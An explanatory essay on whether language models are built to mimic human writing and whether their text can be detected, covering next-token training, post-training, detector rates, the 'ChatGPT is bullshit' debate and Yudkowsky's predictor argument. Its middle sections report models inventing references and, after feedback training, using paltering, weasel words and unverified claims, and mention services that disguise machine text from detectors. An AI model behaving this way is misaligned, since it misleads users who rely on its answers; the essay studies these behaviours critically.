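# Is a language model's purpose to mimic human text, and can its writing then be told from a person's?

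## How language models are trained, and the argument built on it

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing, most of it by people. Some writers conclude from this that the model's purpose is to produce text like a person's, and that nobody can therefore reliably tell from the writing alone whether a person or a machine produced it. Both conclusions depend on details of the training.

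### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. English tokens are mostly whole words, while other languages are split more finely. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein. After "so long and thanks for", a trained model gives "all" a high probability of coming next and "wasn't" a low one. It computes these probabilities with a neural network, a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

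Next-token training sets a model's weights. No person has to mark the model's predictions, because existing text already contains the right answers. A training program gives the model the beginning of a document, checks what probability it assigns to the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. It then moves forward one token and repeats the step, always continuing from the real text rather than from the model's own prediction. Jurafsky and Martin report that Llama 3.1 405B, an openly released model, has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Most training text comes from snapshots of the web. Developers add books and Wikipedia, and remove duplicates, adult pages and toxic passages. The "human text" used in training is therefore a filtered mixture of many people's writing, and a model that matches this mixture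 does not match any one person.

At each step, the training program also computes the cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. With logarithms to base 2, it is measured in bits. If the model gave the right token a probability of 1, the loss is 0 bits; at one half it is 1 bit, and at one quarter it is 2 bits.

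Suppose that the training text contains "so long and thanks for" a hundred times, and that the next word is "all" in fifty cases, "the" in twenty-five and "your" in twenty-five. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) uses the name in its title for shares of this kind, each of them one count divided by another. Three imaginary models would have these average losses over the hundred cases:

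| Model | "all" | "the" | "your" | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shares as the human text | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| Even spread | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.58 |
| Heavily weighted to "all" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.82 |

The sum for the first row is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5. The heavily weighted model does worst, even though "all" is the most common word. Its loss is about 0.7 bits lower than the first row's in each of the fifty cases where "all" comes next, but 1.3 bits higher in each of the other fifty. The loss is therefore lowest for a model that reproduces the whole spread of what people wrote, not for one that always puts most of its weight on the most likely word.

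No other set of probabilities can beat the first row. Write p for the human shares and q for the model's. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, set out the general rule, which is standard in information theory:

average loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p), the entropy of the text, measures how unpredictable people's choices are and does not depend on the model. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log₂(p/q) over the human text, and it measures the penalty for q's departures from p. It cannot be negative, because ln x is at most x − 1 for any positive x, with equality only at x = 1. The sum of p × ln(q/p) over all the words is therefore at most the sum of q − p, which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. Reversing the sign shows that the divergence is at least zero, and it equals zero only when q equals p for every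 word. In the table, the entropy is 1.5 bits and the penalties are 0.08 and 0.32.

The rule extends from single words to whole documents, because a document's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) therefore treat this stage of training as density estimation, which means estimating a probability distribution from examples of it. The optimal model would match the distribution of its training text, but they note that this would require a prohibitive amount of data, so real models only approximate it. They are not persuaded by the criticism that such a model is mere autocomplete, since a human speaker also produces one word at a time.

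### From predictor to assistant

A program can make a predictor write by sampling. It picks the next token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Sampling from the first model in the table would produce "all" half the time, as people did.

Developers seldom sample tokens exactly in proportion to the model's probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin explain that improbable tokens are so numerous that plain random sampling picks one often enough to produce weird sentences. Always taking the most probable token makes the text generic and repetitive. A common compromise is a setting called temperature, which at values below 1 shifts probability from rare tokens to more probable ones. At a temperature of 0.5, the program in effect squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so ½, ¼, ¼ becomes two-thirds,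 one-sixth, one-sixth. At that setting, a model that matched human word frequencies perfectly would use "all" a third more often than people do.

A base model is a model that has been trained to predict the next token on a large body of text but has not been trained further as an assistant. It continues text, which is often not what a user wants. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example in which an early GPT model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable continuation, since many web pages are lists of such exercises.

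Developers turn a base model into an assistant by post-training. They first train it on example answers to instructions, chosen to show the wanted behaviour, using the same next-token loss. They then train it with rewards for answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and so changes the probabilities themselves rather than adding a removable layer of politeness. The proof that the loss is lowest at the human distribution therefore applies only to the base model. Training on chosen answers and rewards changes the target, so human writing in general is no longer necessarily optimal.

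### The vocabulary of detection

Style-based inference means concluding who or what wrote a text from its wording alone, without drafts, logs or hidden marks. A detector is a program, or a model given instructions, that judges whether a text is machine-written. Fortune (2025) describes the usual output as a score, often a probability. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector labels machine-written, and the detection rate is the share of machine-written texts it labels correctly. Some detectors use perplexity, which measures how poorly a given language model predicts a text. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss in bits per token, so predictable text scores low. The first model in the table has a perplexity of about 2.8, slightly below the 3 that would result from choosing among three equally likely words.

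Both rates assume that someone has already sorted the texts correctly into human and machine, but Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, found no consistent definition of machine-generated text in the research. One definition they cite covers any text that a machine "produced, modified, or extended", which would include a person's own essay after a chatbot has corrected the grammar. Another covers only text that is cohesive, grammatically sound and pertinent, which would exclude a model's failed attempts. A model's draft that a person has edited is also hard to classify. They argue that in practice detectors target a subset of what models can write, probably the output of the most common and direct requests.

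### The argument in four steps

The case against telling people and machines apart by style starts from the mathematics of next-token training and runs as follows:

1. Training rewards a model for matching human-written text.
2. Human-like text is therefore the product that the model is built to make.
3. A better model therefore leaves fewer traces of the machine in its writing.
4. Style therefore cannot establish that a machine wrote a text.

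The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *AI detection tools cannot prove that text is AI-generated*, argues almost directly from how models are trained to the impossibility of proving that a model wrote a text. Goedecke writes that models learn to generate text as close as possible to their training data, so a model trained on Shakespeare will sound like Shakespeare. On this view, a thousand models trained on a thousand different bodies of text would share no signature that marked them as machines. The impossibility of proof follows "almost a priori", because whatever a model writes is "the kind of thing that could have been generated by a human".

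A person could type any string of words, so saying that a person "could have" written a text does not distinguish it from any other. A detector can work only if people and models differ in how often they write in a given way. At temperature 0.5, the model writes "all" two-thirds of the time, while people write it half the time. A single "all" does not identify the model, but over 300 independent uses of the phrase, people would write "all" about 150 times and the model about 200 times. The standard deviation of the human count is under nine, so people would almost never reach 200 by chance. Goedecke claims only that detectors cannot *prove* machine authorship, which is right if proof means leaving no possible doubt. The a priori argument does not establish the stronger claim that nobody can reliably tell machine text from human text.

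Goedecke concedes that many machine-written replies on Twitter are obvious at a glance. Current assistants have a "house style", and Claude often sounds like ChatGPT although the two models had different training on at least partly different data. The proposed explanation is that reward and safety tuning in post-training push all the strong models towards the same tone, which a classifier can learn to recognise. Technically skilled users could avoid that tone by choosing an unusual model, but most people who want an essay written will open ChatGPT or Claude, so a fairly simple detector might get "90% of the way" to catching most machine-written essays. Goedecke finds this argument "fairly compelling", but cautions that a flag from such a detector is much weaker evidence when few of the essays are machine-written.

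Lin attributes the familiar assistant voice to somewhat different causes, namely low-temperature sampling and the long, cautious instructions that companies place before the user's request. Experiments would be needed to measure how much each factor contributes, but all of them take effect after the base model is complete. Goedecke's claim that the training data sets the voice may therefore be right about base models, but the assistants would still have a detectable house style.

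### Four meanings of "purpose"

The broader argument needs the second step, though Goedecke's does not, and that step depends on what "built to make" means. In the narrowest sense, a model's purpose is its training objective, the quantity that training reduces. For a base model, this is the mismatch with human text. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), a paper on whether a model's words can refer to things in the world, calls a similar concept the "proximate function", which for language models is "plainly next-token prediction". It distinguishes this from ultimate functions, the broader goals that a model achieves through prediction.

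Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, write in *The Persona Selection Model* that developers "don't ultimately want predictive models". Developers want what a model has to learn in order to predict well. In their example, a page asks for 347 × 28 and begins a worked solution, and the model needs the method of long multiplication to continue it correctly. Mimicry is a means of getting the model to do the arithmetic. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* makes a similar claim about design, using the philosopher Ruth Millikan's term "proper function". It argues that the proper function designers intend for a language model is to yield true sentences relevant to particular queries.

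A company's account of its own aims is good evidence of them, and the failure with the moon landing shows why a company would want more than a plausible continuation. Developers may still care whether a model's writing resembles a person's. An assistant has to write fluent, idiomatic prose, and the easiest source of it is what people have already written. But a developer can want prose that reads well without wanting readers to mistake it for a person's.

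Something's purpose can also change after it is first designed. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) starts from the view that a thing's function is what its makers designed it to do, and gives the example of Play-Doh, which was once a wallpaper cleaner and is now known as a toy. The paper applies the same reasoning to language models, arguing that the training after the next-word stage is enough to make them more than next-word predictors.

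Function by selection, the third sense, does not depend on anyone's intentions. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping, and that is why hearts exist today. Training is similar in that it strengthens whatever produced good scores. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) applies this idea to each stage of training. A model with next-token training alone has the function of predicting the most probable next token. Later training on human judgements discourages inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate, so a model can acquire the function of giving appropriate ones. The analogy with hearts is open to dispute. *The Vector Grounding Problem* treats it as widely accepted that such models undergo something like learning, but as less clear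 that they undergo the relevant kind of selection.

The last purpose to consider is the user's. Most users want a summary, a working program or a letter, and do not much care whether the result sounds like a person. Some, however, want only for the text to pass as human. Goedecke describes a trade in "humanizing" services, which run machine-written text through another language model so that detectors will score it as human. The purpose of that use is mimicry, whatever the developer intended.

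The first step of the argument depends only on the training objective, and it is correct for base models. The second step depends on either the developer's aim or a function the model acquired through selection, and the training objective alone establishes neither. Selection does suggest that a base model's function is to produce human-like text, but an assistant's later training may have replaced that function or added another on top of it.

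Whether the third step holds depends on what "better" means. If a better model is one with a lower next-token loss, its divergence from human text has shrunk, and the step is sound for a base model sampled without adjustment. But developers and customers mostly use "better" to mean that a model gives more useful answers, and the step does not follow from that meaning, because a model can become more useful without writing more like a person. A user who wants to pass as human can still make usefulness and human-likeness rise together, through instructions or further training, so the step may hold for that user even though it fails for everyone else.

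The fourth step does not depend on any sense of "purpose". Whether style can reveal a machine depends on how much the writing of models differs from that of people, and on how much text there is to examine. A forged banknote is made to pass as genuine but may still fail under an ultraviolet lamp. Two factories can produce indistinguishable screws without either trying to copy the other.

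## The claim that ChatGPT's function is to imitate human speech

The fullest argument that a chatbot's purpose is mimicry is *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow. They object to the common practice of calling a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations", as if the program had tried to perceive the world and failed. They think it made no such attempt. "ChatGPT's primary function is to imitate human speech", they write, and the same process produces its true sentences and its false ones.

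Their main concern is truth, but they also remark that ChatGPT's text is typically indistinguishable from that of an average English speaker. The only test they offer is for readers to try the program themselves. If they are right about its function, the second step of the argument that style can't distinguish people from machines is correct for ChatGPT as well as for base models.

### Frankfurt's bullshitter

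The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt made "bullshit" a technical term in a 1986 essay. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to lead other people away from it, whereas a bullshitter does not care whether a statement is true. Hicks and colleagues give the example of a student who has not done the reading and wants to sound knowledgeable. Some of the student's remarks may be right, but only by luck or because the right answer sounds good.

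Frankfurt thought that the bullshitter also hides what he is doing. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a blog post about the paper, reprints the passage: "What he does necessarily attempt to deceive us about is his enterprise." The student wants the class to hear a comment on the book, but is really trying to get through the hour.

Hicks and colleagues point out that some of Frankfurt's own examples lack this extra deceit. Fania Pascal, who was ill, told her friend Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. She did not know how such a dog feels, but she was hardly trying to fool him about that. Hicks and colleagues therefore distinguish soft bullshit, which is anything said or written without concern for its truth, from hard bullshit, which also involves an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to.

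"ChatGPT is bullshit" confidently states that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit, whether or not the program has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it has some, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing text. A rock doesn't intend to tell the truth either, as the paper admits, and nobody calls rocks bullshitters. The paper replies that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces what look like assertions, and that its design makes it good at bullshit in a way that a pen or a dictionary is not. Even the soft charge therefore depends on a claim about what ChatGPT's makers designed it to do, since without that claim the program's indifference to truth would be no more interesting than a rock's.

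### Two ways to give a program an aim

Hard bullshit requires something like an intention to deceive, which is difficult to find in a program. Hicks and colleagues try to establish such an intention by appealing to selection and prediction, and they concede that this commits them to controversial views about the mind.

The argument from selection relies on the theory that a heart's function is to pump blood because hearts were selected for doing so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers who explain mental content by function usually allow a similar process to take the place of natural selection, and breeding is an obvious candidate. Hicks and colleagues describe ChatGPT's training as quite similar to artificial selection, and they think such processes are directed in the same way as human intentions. On their account,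 training gave ChatGPT the aim of presenting itself as a conversational partner, not of conveying facts.

The theory does not fully support the argument. Some mimicry in nature does have the function of deceiving. Hoverflies have wasp-like stripes because birds mistook their striped ancestors for wasps and left them alone. But in next-token training, a model can learn to predict a bus timetable or computer code without anyone forming a belief about where the prediction came from. People do grade answers during post-training, but they know that a model wrote them. This kind of selection can give a model the function of matching human writing. It could give a model the function of fooling readers about the author only if fooling them earned the reward, as it might when someone trains a model to pass as human.

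The argument from prediction relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a system as if it had beliefs and desires whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well, without first settling what goes on inside it. Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT's behaviour is easier to predict if one expects it to bluff than if one assumes it wants to tell the truth. They also argue that people who think it hallucinates will expect better inputs to fix the problem, but report that connecting chatbots to search engines and to the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha had brought only limited improvement. In one of their examples, researchers asked ChatGPT for evidence on a biological subject and received five references, none of them to a real paper, with identification numbers that belonged to unrelated articles.

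Those failures date from 2023. The stance's value depends on how well it predicts behaviour now, and someone who expects a present-day assistant to fake its way through any difficult calculation will usually be wrong. The examples also fail to separate two aims that Hicks and colleagues treat as one. A system that "wanted" to satisfy the person asking would invent references just as readily as one that "wanted" to seem human. Telling these aims apart requires a case in which they call for different behaviour, such as asking ChatGPT whether it is a person. It ordinarily answers that it is an AI, which works against the aim Hicks and colleagues attribute to it, that of portraying itself as a person.

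Hicks and colleagues knew that ChatGPT had other purposes. They note that a chatbot's factual errors would be pretty minor if its only point were to mimic human speech. But companies planned to use chatbots for web search and to assist doctors and therapists, where errors matter a great deal. Hicks and colleagues take these plans as a warning that the companies are using the wrong tool. The plans are also evidence against their account of the design, because they show that the people who build and sell chatbots want them to do more than imitate speech. Hicks and colleagues infer the designers' aim from the mechanism, which produces likely continuations of text. A mechanism is weak evidence of an aim, since a mechanical clock works by letting a weight fall, but people buy it to tell the time.

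### When a function changes

Hicks and colleagues describe how ChatGPT is built in terms of next-word prediction and sampling, but leave out the post-training that turned a predictor into an assistant. Their opponents rely on that stage. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, by the philosophers Alex Grzankowski, Stephen Downes and Patrick Forber, appeared in the same year. It argues against the view that these models only predict tokens, but the argument applies equally to the view that they only imitate.

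Grzankowski and colleagues argue that a new use gives a thing a new function only when somebody reworks the thing to serve that use. Play-Doh was a wallpaper cleaner, and it became a toy when its manufacturer began to sell it as one and then improved it for play by adding colours and moulds. Children's play alone did not change its function. WD-40, by contrast, is a spray whose initials refer to water displacement, though many people successfully use it to loosen rust or lubricate hinges. Grzankowski and colleagues find little evidence that the company has changed the basic product to make it better at those jobs, so they conclude that it remains a water displacer that people also use as a lubricant.

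They first apply this test to a more extreme reduction, which calls a language model a number cruncher rather than a next-token predictor because it does nothing but arithmetic on long lists of numbers. They reply that training adjusted the arithmetic according to how well it predicted tokens, and that the objective and rewards determine which description of the machine matters. But developers then adjust the same model according to how well it answers questions, writes medical reports or keeps an agreeable tone. Anyone who used the objective to get from "number cruncher" to "token predictor" must therefore go on to something like "question answerer". This makes an assistant like Play-Doh, while a base model used to answer questions without further training would be like WD-40.

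Hicks and colleagues partly anticipated this. They mention OpenAI's plan to improve accuracy by training models in step-by-step reasoning, and doubt whether the result would still be a large language model "rather than some broader form of AI". If that training can produce a different kind of system, a verdict on the earlier kind does not automatically apply to assistants trained this way.

### The gene's-eye view

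Grzankowski and colleagues' second argument concerns explanation rather than function. They imagine two language models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both work by predicting tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why only the baseball model is good at naming who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s and only the baking model can describe how to whisk an egg. To explain that, we have to consider what each model has learned about how words fit together in its subject.

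The "just next-token prediction" view has been compared to the gene's-eye view of evolution, which George Williams put forward in 1966 and Richard Dawkins popularized ten years later. On that view, natural selection acts only on genes and not on anything larger. Critics replied that genes must work together in a genome, and that selection on the whole genome can oppose selection on its parts. For instance, a "selfish" genetic element spreads by making extra copies of itself even when the copies damage the genome that carries them. A biologist who looks only at competition between genes will miss the opposing selection on the genome. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, the units that get copied, from interactors, the units that interact with their environment and succeed or fail there. In the comparison, tokens are like replicators, and the sentences and paragraphs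 made from them are like interactors.

The comparison is a good argument against the claim that token prediction explains everything about a model, but a weaker one against Hicks and colleagues, who could accept all of it. A forger also needs to know how a whole painting is composed, and a program that imitates human speech has to produce coherent paragraphs because people do. The argument about changed functions is a more serious objection to their view.

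### What later training selects

The same paper describes a formal link between learning and evolution that allows a more exact test. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, a program tries out responses, and each response becomes more likely in proportion to the reward it earns. Natural selection changes the make-up of a population by a similar rule, with reproductive success in the place of reward:

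new share = old share × payoff ÷ average payoff

An imaginary case, simpler than real training, shows what the selection theory implies. People who see a certain question on a web forum answer it a quarter of the time and make a joke three-quarters of the time, and a base model has learned to do the same. Graders then award three points for an answer and one for a joke. The average score is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5, so the share of answers rises to 0.25 × 3 ÷ 1.5, or a half. A second round raises it to three-quarters, and a third to nine-tenths. The model now answers nine times in ten because answers scored higher, and it has mostly stopped matching the forum. If a function is the effect that explains why a trait survived, then the function of this behaviour is to answer the question.

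The selection theory also fits post-training better than next-token training. Selection needs variants that compete. During reward training, a model produces various answers, and the program strengthens those that score well. Next-token training only moves the probabilities towards what a person wrote, which is closer to copying than to selection. The theory that Hicks and colleagues use to attribute an aim to ChatGPT therefore applies best to the stage they leave out, where the rewards favour something other than imitation.

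Defenders of the claim could reply that graders may like an answer partly because it sounds like a considerate person, in which case training also selected for a human manner. This is quite plausible for a companion chatbot, whose customers want company. For an assistant that people use to fix code or summarise a contract, the human manner looks more like a by-product of something useful, as a heart's thump is a by-product of pumping blood. Researchers could test this by giving graders a correct answer in mechanical prose and a wrong one in warm, natural prose, and seeing which they reward.

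None of this shows that assistants care about truth, and there is evidence that the answers people approve of are not always the truthful ones. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after training on human feedback and found that four habits became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. *The Polite Liar* (2025) goes too far in arguing that post-training on human preferences builds indifference to truth into the design because it rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, "none of which encode truth". Graders mark down errors that they notice, and in mathematics and programming a program can often check the answer itself.

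This result undermines any hope that later training simply replaces bluffing with honesty. It is also awkward for Hicks and colleagues, who derive bullshit from imitation, because bullshit increased during the stage of training when imitation was no longer the target. The graders' approval seems to have produced the increase. So an assistant can be a bullshitter without having imitation as its function.

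### The replies

Several philosophers have objected that a program cannot be indifferent to truth because it cannot have attitudes. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a short reply to the paper, questions whether a concept with moral content fits a statistical model. In *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject "bullshit", "hallucination" and "confabulation" because they think none of these metaphors helps anyone understand a chatbot's factual errors. They may be right about the vocabulary, but a claim about function can still hold without it, since hearts have a function but no attitudes.

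The replies most relevant to purpose come from Andrew Routledge, a political theorist at the University of Liverpool. In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), he argues that earlier critics did not fully answer Hicks and colleagues on their own terms, and he uses philosophical theories of function to do so. In Larry Wright's theory, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. A commercial product's function therefore depends on why it has stayed on the market. People who keep paying for an assistant mostly do so because its answers save them work. Another theory, by Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, ties an artefact's function to the plans for use that designers pass on to users. OpenAI's plan is for users to ask ChatGPT for help, and sounding natural is part of how it provides that help.

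Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, disputes the charge that ChatGPT bullshits because it is indifferent to truth. Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive, and an actor who rehearses a script is indifferent to its truth without bullshitting anyone. Routledge also compares a language model to a compass. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but it helps people find geographic north because magnetic and geographic north roughly agree. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" makes the sentence true.

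Hicks and colleagues had already allowed that likely sentences are often true, but they did not think this mattered, because good bullshit usually contains some truth. The compass comparison adds an account of when to trust ChatGPT. Magnetic north is a good guide to true north in most places but a bad one near the pole. Similarly, likely wording is a good guide to Shakespeare's titles, which thousands of writers have repeated, but a bad one to the identification number of an obscure biology paper, which almost nobody has repeated. Given this comparison, we would expect errors like the five invented references.

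Tracking the truth may not be enough to escape the charge of bullshit. In the conference talk *Output first*, Wyatt (2026) retells an example from the philosopher Florian Cova. A tourist in Nice asks about a dish and is told that it is the "Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence", which turns out to be sardines in oil. The name tracks the dish's contents, and an experienced diner could work them out, but it is still bullshit.

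Wyatt takes up an objection by David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan, who noted in 2025 that models fine-tuned for correctness do appear to track truth, and who proposed judging the output instead of the process. On Wyatt's version, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it advances none of the inquiry's aims. A list of five nonexistent articles is therefore bullshit, but a report from Claude that finds real flaws in a draft paper is not. Hicks and colleagues have to call both bullshit, though few people who had just used that report to correct their paper would agree. However, Wyatt's definition can also count an honest mistake as bullshit, such as a careful measurement with a faulty instrument, and so loses the contrast that interested Frankfurt. It also makes bullshit useless as evidence of a machine's purpose, because a machine built for any purpose can produce a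 bad result.

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) also focuses on how text is produced, but doesn't discuss whether the model cares about truth. Its test is whether the relevant facts can influence the production or correction of the text. They can when a model runs its own code and receives an error message. Users' approval is a slower route, because it arrives late and seldom identifies which sentence was wrong. This test explains more than the label "bullshit machine" does, since one assistant may have a good route to the facts for programming and hardly any for last week's local news. It also implies that indifference to truth depends on an assistant's connections to the world and has little to do with the purpose of its prose.

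The Glasgow philosophers still defend their claim about ChatGPT's design, though post-training casts more doubt on it than on their other claims. In July 2024 they published a popular version of their argument in Scientific American, *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. They wrote that if ChatGPT intends anything, "it intends to produce convincing humanlike text", and that it bullshits even when it says true things. The University of Glasgow's *Dr Michael Hicks* page lists a 2026 paper by the three, *LLMs bullshit by design*, which replies to a critic named Licon.

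### What each view predicts about style

An assistant whose purpose is to be useful has no need to conceal that its text comes from a machine and no particular need to advertise it, so a recognisable habit of style can last for as long as users do not mind it. When asked for 347 × 28, it should answer 9,716 at once, whereas a perfect imitation of a person would pause and sometimes get it wrong. If an assistant's function were to make readers think that a person was writing, anything that gave it away would be a defect. Developers would probably remove such features as they found them, and each new model would probably be harder to recognise than the last.

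Routledge describes students who want to pass off an assistant's work as their own. Some take its flawless grammar and make it "a bit shitter", as one put it, while those who know less about AI leave in warning signs such as the em dash. If the assistant's function were to hide its origin, it would be odd that students have to disguise its writing themselves.

But AI-generated text can go unnoticed without any attempt to disguise it. Routledge also cites researchers at the University of Reading who submitted AI-generated coursework in a range of modules. Markers failed to detect 94 per cent of it, and gave it grades about half a classification above the average student's. A good exam answer looks much the same whether its writer is trying to be useful or to pass as a student, so the two functions would produce similar prose on this kind of task.

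The habits that distinguish an assistant's writing may not be exclusive to machines. *The BS-meter* (2024) accepts the claim that ChatGPT produces bullshit, and builds a statistical model of bullshit by contrasting ChatGPT's prose with scientific writing. The same features appeared in the kind of political language that George Orwell criticised and in the language of what the anthropologist David Graeber called "bullshit jobs". A reader who tries to recognise ChatGPT by its empty prose will therefore sometimes mistake a person's writing for ChatGPT's.

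## Whether a model trained to predict text is an imitator

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. GPTs are OpenAI's language models, which are trained to predict the next token of a text. Yudkowsky disputes two ideas that the word "imitator" suggests about a base model, that it can be no better than the people it copies and that it works in something like the way they do.

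### Text that is harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky's main example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. A line might read "8,633, 89, 97". The writer only has to pick two primes, multiply them and put the answer first. A model reading from left to right is given 8,633 and has to find 89, which could take 24 trial divisions, one for each prime up to 89. If each number is a single token and the smaller prime always comes first, a model that can't factor, and treats all 21 two-digit primes as equally likely, has a loss of log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits, on the token 89, compared with zero for a model that can factor.

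Multiplying two large random primes is quick, but factoring their product is commonly assumed to be intractable, as Cao and Vempala (2025) note in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. Training would therefore keep rewarding better factoring long after the model had surpassed the person who typed the list. Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT to learn to factor products of large primes. He uses the list to show that the training task can require more ability than the writer has.

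He contrasts next-token training with a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one neural network produces examples and another tries to tell them from real ones. The first network could fool the second by choosing its own primes and multiplying them, as the human writer did. A next-token predictor can't succeed this way, because its loss depends on which primes the writer chose.

Ordinary writing contains milder examples of text that is harder to predict than to write. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, a model has to anticipate how the experiment came out. A writer may spend days on a passage that the model has to predict with a fixed amount of calculation per token. The model also has to predict which mistakes people make. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows someone well enough to play their errors on cue without being as error-prone herself. He calls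 it a "naked mathematical truth" that predicting text is harder than being a human, and concludes that it would be surprising if a model did it by thinking as people do.

### The task and the trained model

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher at Charles University in Prague, agreed that the task of predicting text has no ceiling at human ability, but thought the comparison with being human was confused. On one theory of the brain, people also learn by predicting what their senses will tell them next, which has no ceiling either. For example, a friend of Kulveit's helped analyse the particle collisions that revealed the Higgs boson, which required good predictions of a very complicated machine. Neither brains nor language models can predict perfectly, so we can't say which has the harder task without stating how well each must do.

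Kulveit also argued that we can infer little from an objective about what a system with limited resources will learn. Some people would love to predict lottery numbers, but we can't conclude much about them from that. Another critic imagined a game of rock, paper, scissors in which you see an encrypted version of your opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a program that wins a third of its games may have learned nothing about encryption. Similarly, a language model will gain more from learning grammar and common facts than from trying to factor huge numbers.

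Limited resources might make a model think more like a person. If someone's mistakes have a systematic cause, the most efficient way to predict them may be to go through the same faulty reasoning. Random slips can't be predicted this way, and a model would waste capacity trying to foresee them. Whether a model reasons as the writer does or predicts the writer's words by some other method therefore depends on which uses fewer resources, and the training objective doesn't determine that.

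Yudkowsky replied that he was answering people who thought a model trained on human text could not become more capable than the people who wrote it, and that he had not meant to compare perfect versions of the two tasks. As an answer to them, his argument succeeds, and the example of the prime numbers is enough to support it.

A reviewer commenting on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* raised a different objection, that the essay shows the models are trained to predict, but its title and last line are about what the trained models are. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) describes several views of language models that distinguish the training objective from the trained model, on the ground that the model need not share the objective's nature. The objection applies equally to "imitator", since either word could describe the training without describing what goes on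 inside the model.

The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar point in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Evolution shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is thinking about numbers, and a monk can use the same brain to choose celibacy. Alexander also describes research at Anthropic into how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents quantities, such as the number of characters already in the line, as positions along a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the helices. People don't decide where to start a new line that way. So Yudkowsky may well be right that models produce human-looking text by inhuman means, but researchers had to examine the model to show it.

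### One model and many writers

The pseudonymous researcher Janus proposed calling models trained to predict text "simulators" in September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Janus compared a model to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text to the things those laws govern. The laws have no goals, although some of the creatures that obey them do. Likewise, a base model can continue a smuggler's plan, a news report or both sides of a quarrel, so it would be a mistake to attribute any one character's opinions to the model.

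Kulveit and colleagues explain why a predictor has to be so versatile. If someone is overheard saying that a woman drew her sword and threatened heretics with death, they could be describing medieval history, a fantasy novel or a video game, and a good guess at the next sentence has to allow for all three. A model faces the same uncertainty at the start of almost every document.

As words are sampled, they narrow the range of writers the text could have come from. Suppose an opening is equally likely to have come from a British or an American writer, so the model gives "colour" and "color" the same probability. If the program picks "colour", the model should later give "favourite" a higher probability than "favorite". Over many samples, half the documents will be British and half American, and few will mix the two. A base model that predicted perfectly would therefore write in as many styles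 as its training text contains, with no single style of its own for a reader to recognise.

Yudkowsky's essay ends by rejecting "simulator" as well. One critic who sided with him pointed to lists in which each hash is followed by its original text. A hash is a code that anyone can compute from a text but nobody can practically reverse, so the writer had the text first. A model given only the hash couldn't re-enact the writer's steps, because it would lack the text they started from. Defenders of Janus answered that the model simulates how text develops, not what goes on in a writer's head. They compared it to a weather program that has learned patterns from past weather and doesn't calculate the movement of the air piece by piece. This weaker sense of "simulator" is compatible with everything Yudkowsky says about difficulty.

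### Copying a process and matching its output

Imitating human writing can mean producing text the way people do, or producing text with the same statistics as theirs. A computer can generate the numbers from one to six with equal probability without rolling a die, and nobody could tell from a list of the results that no die was used. Yudkowsky, Kulveit and Alexander are mostly arguing about the process, whereas inferences from style are based only on the output.

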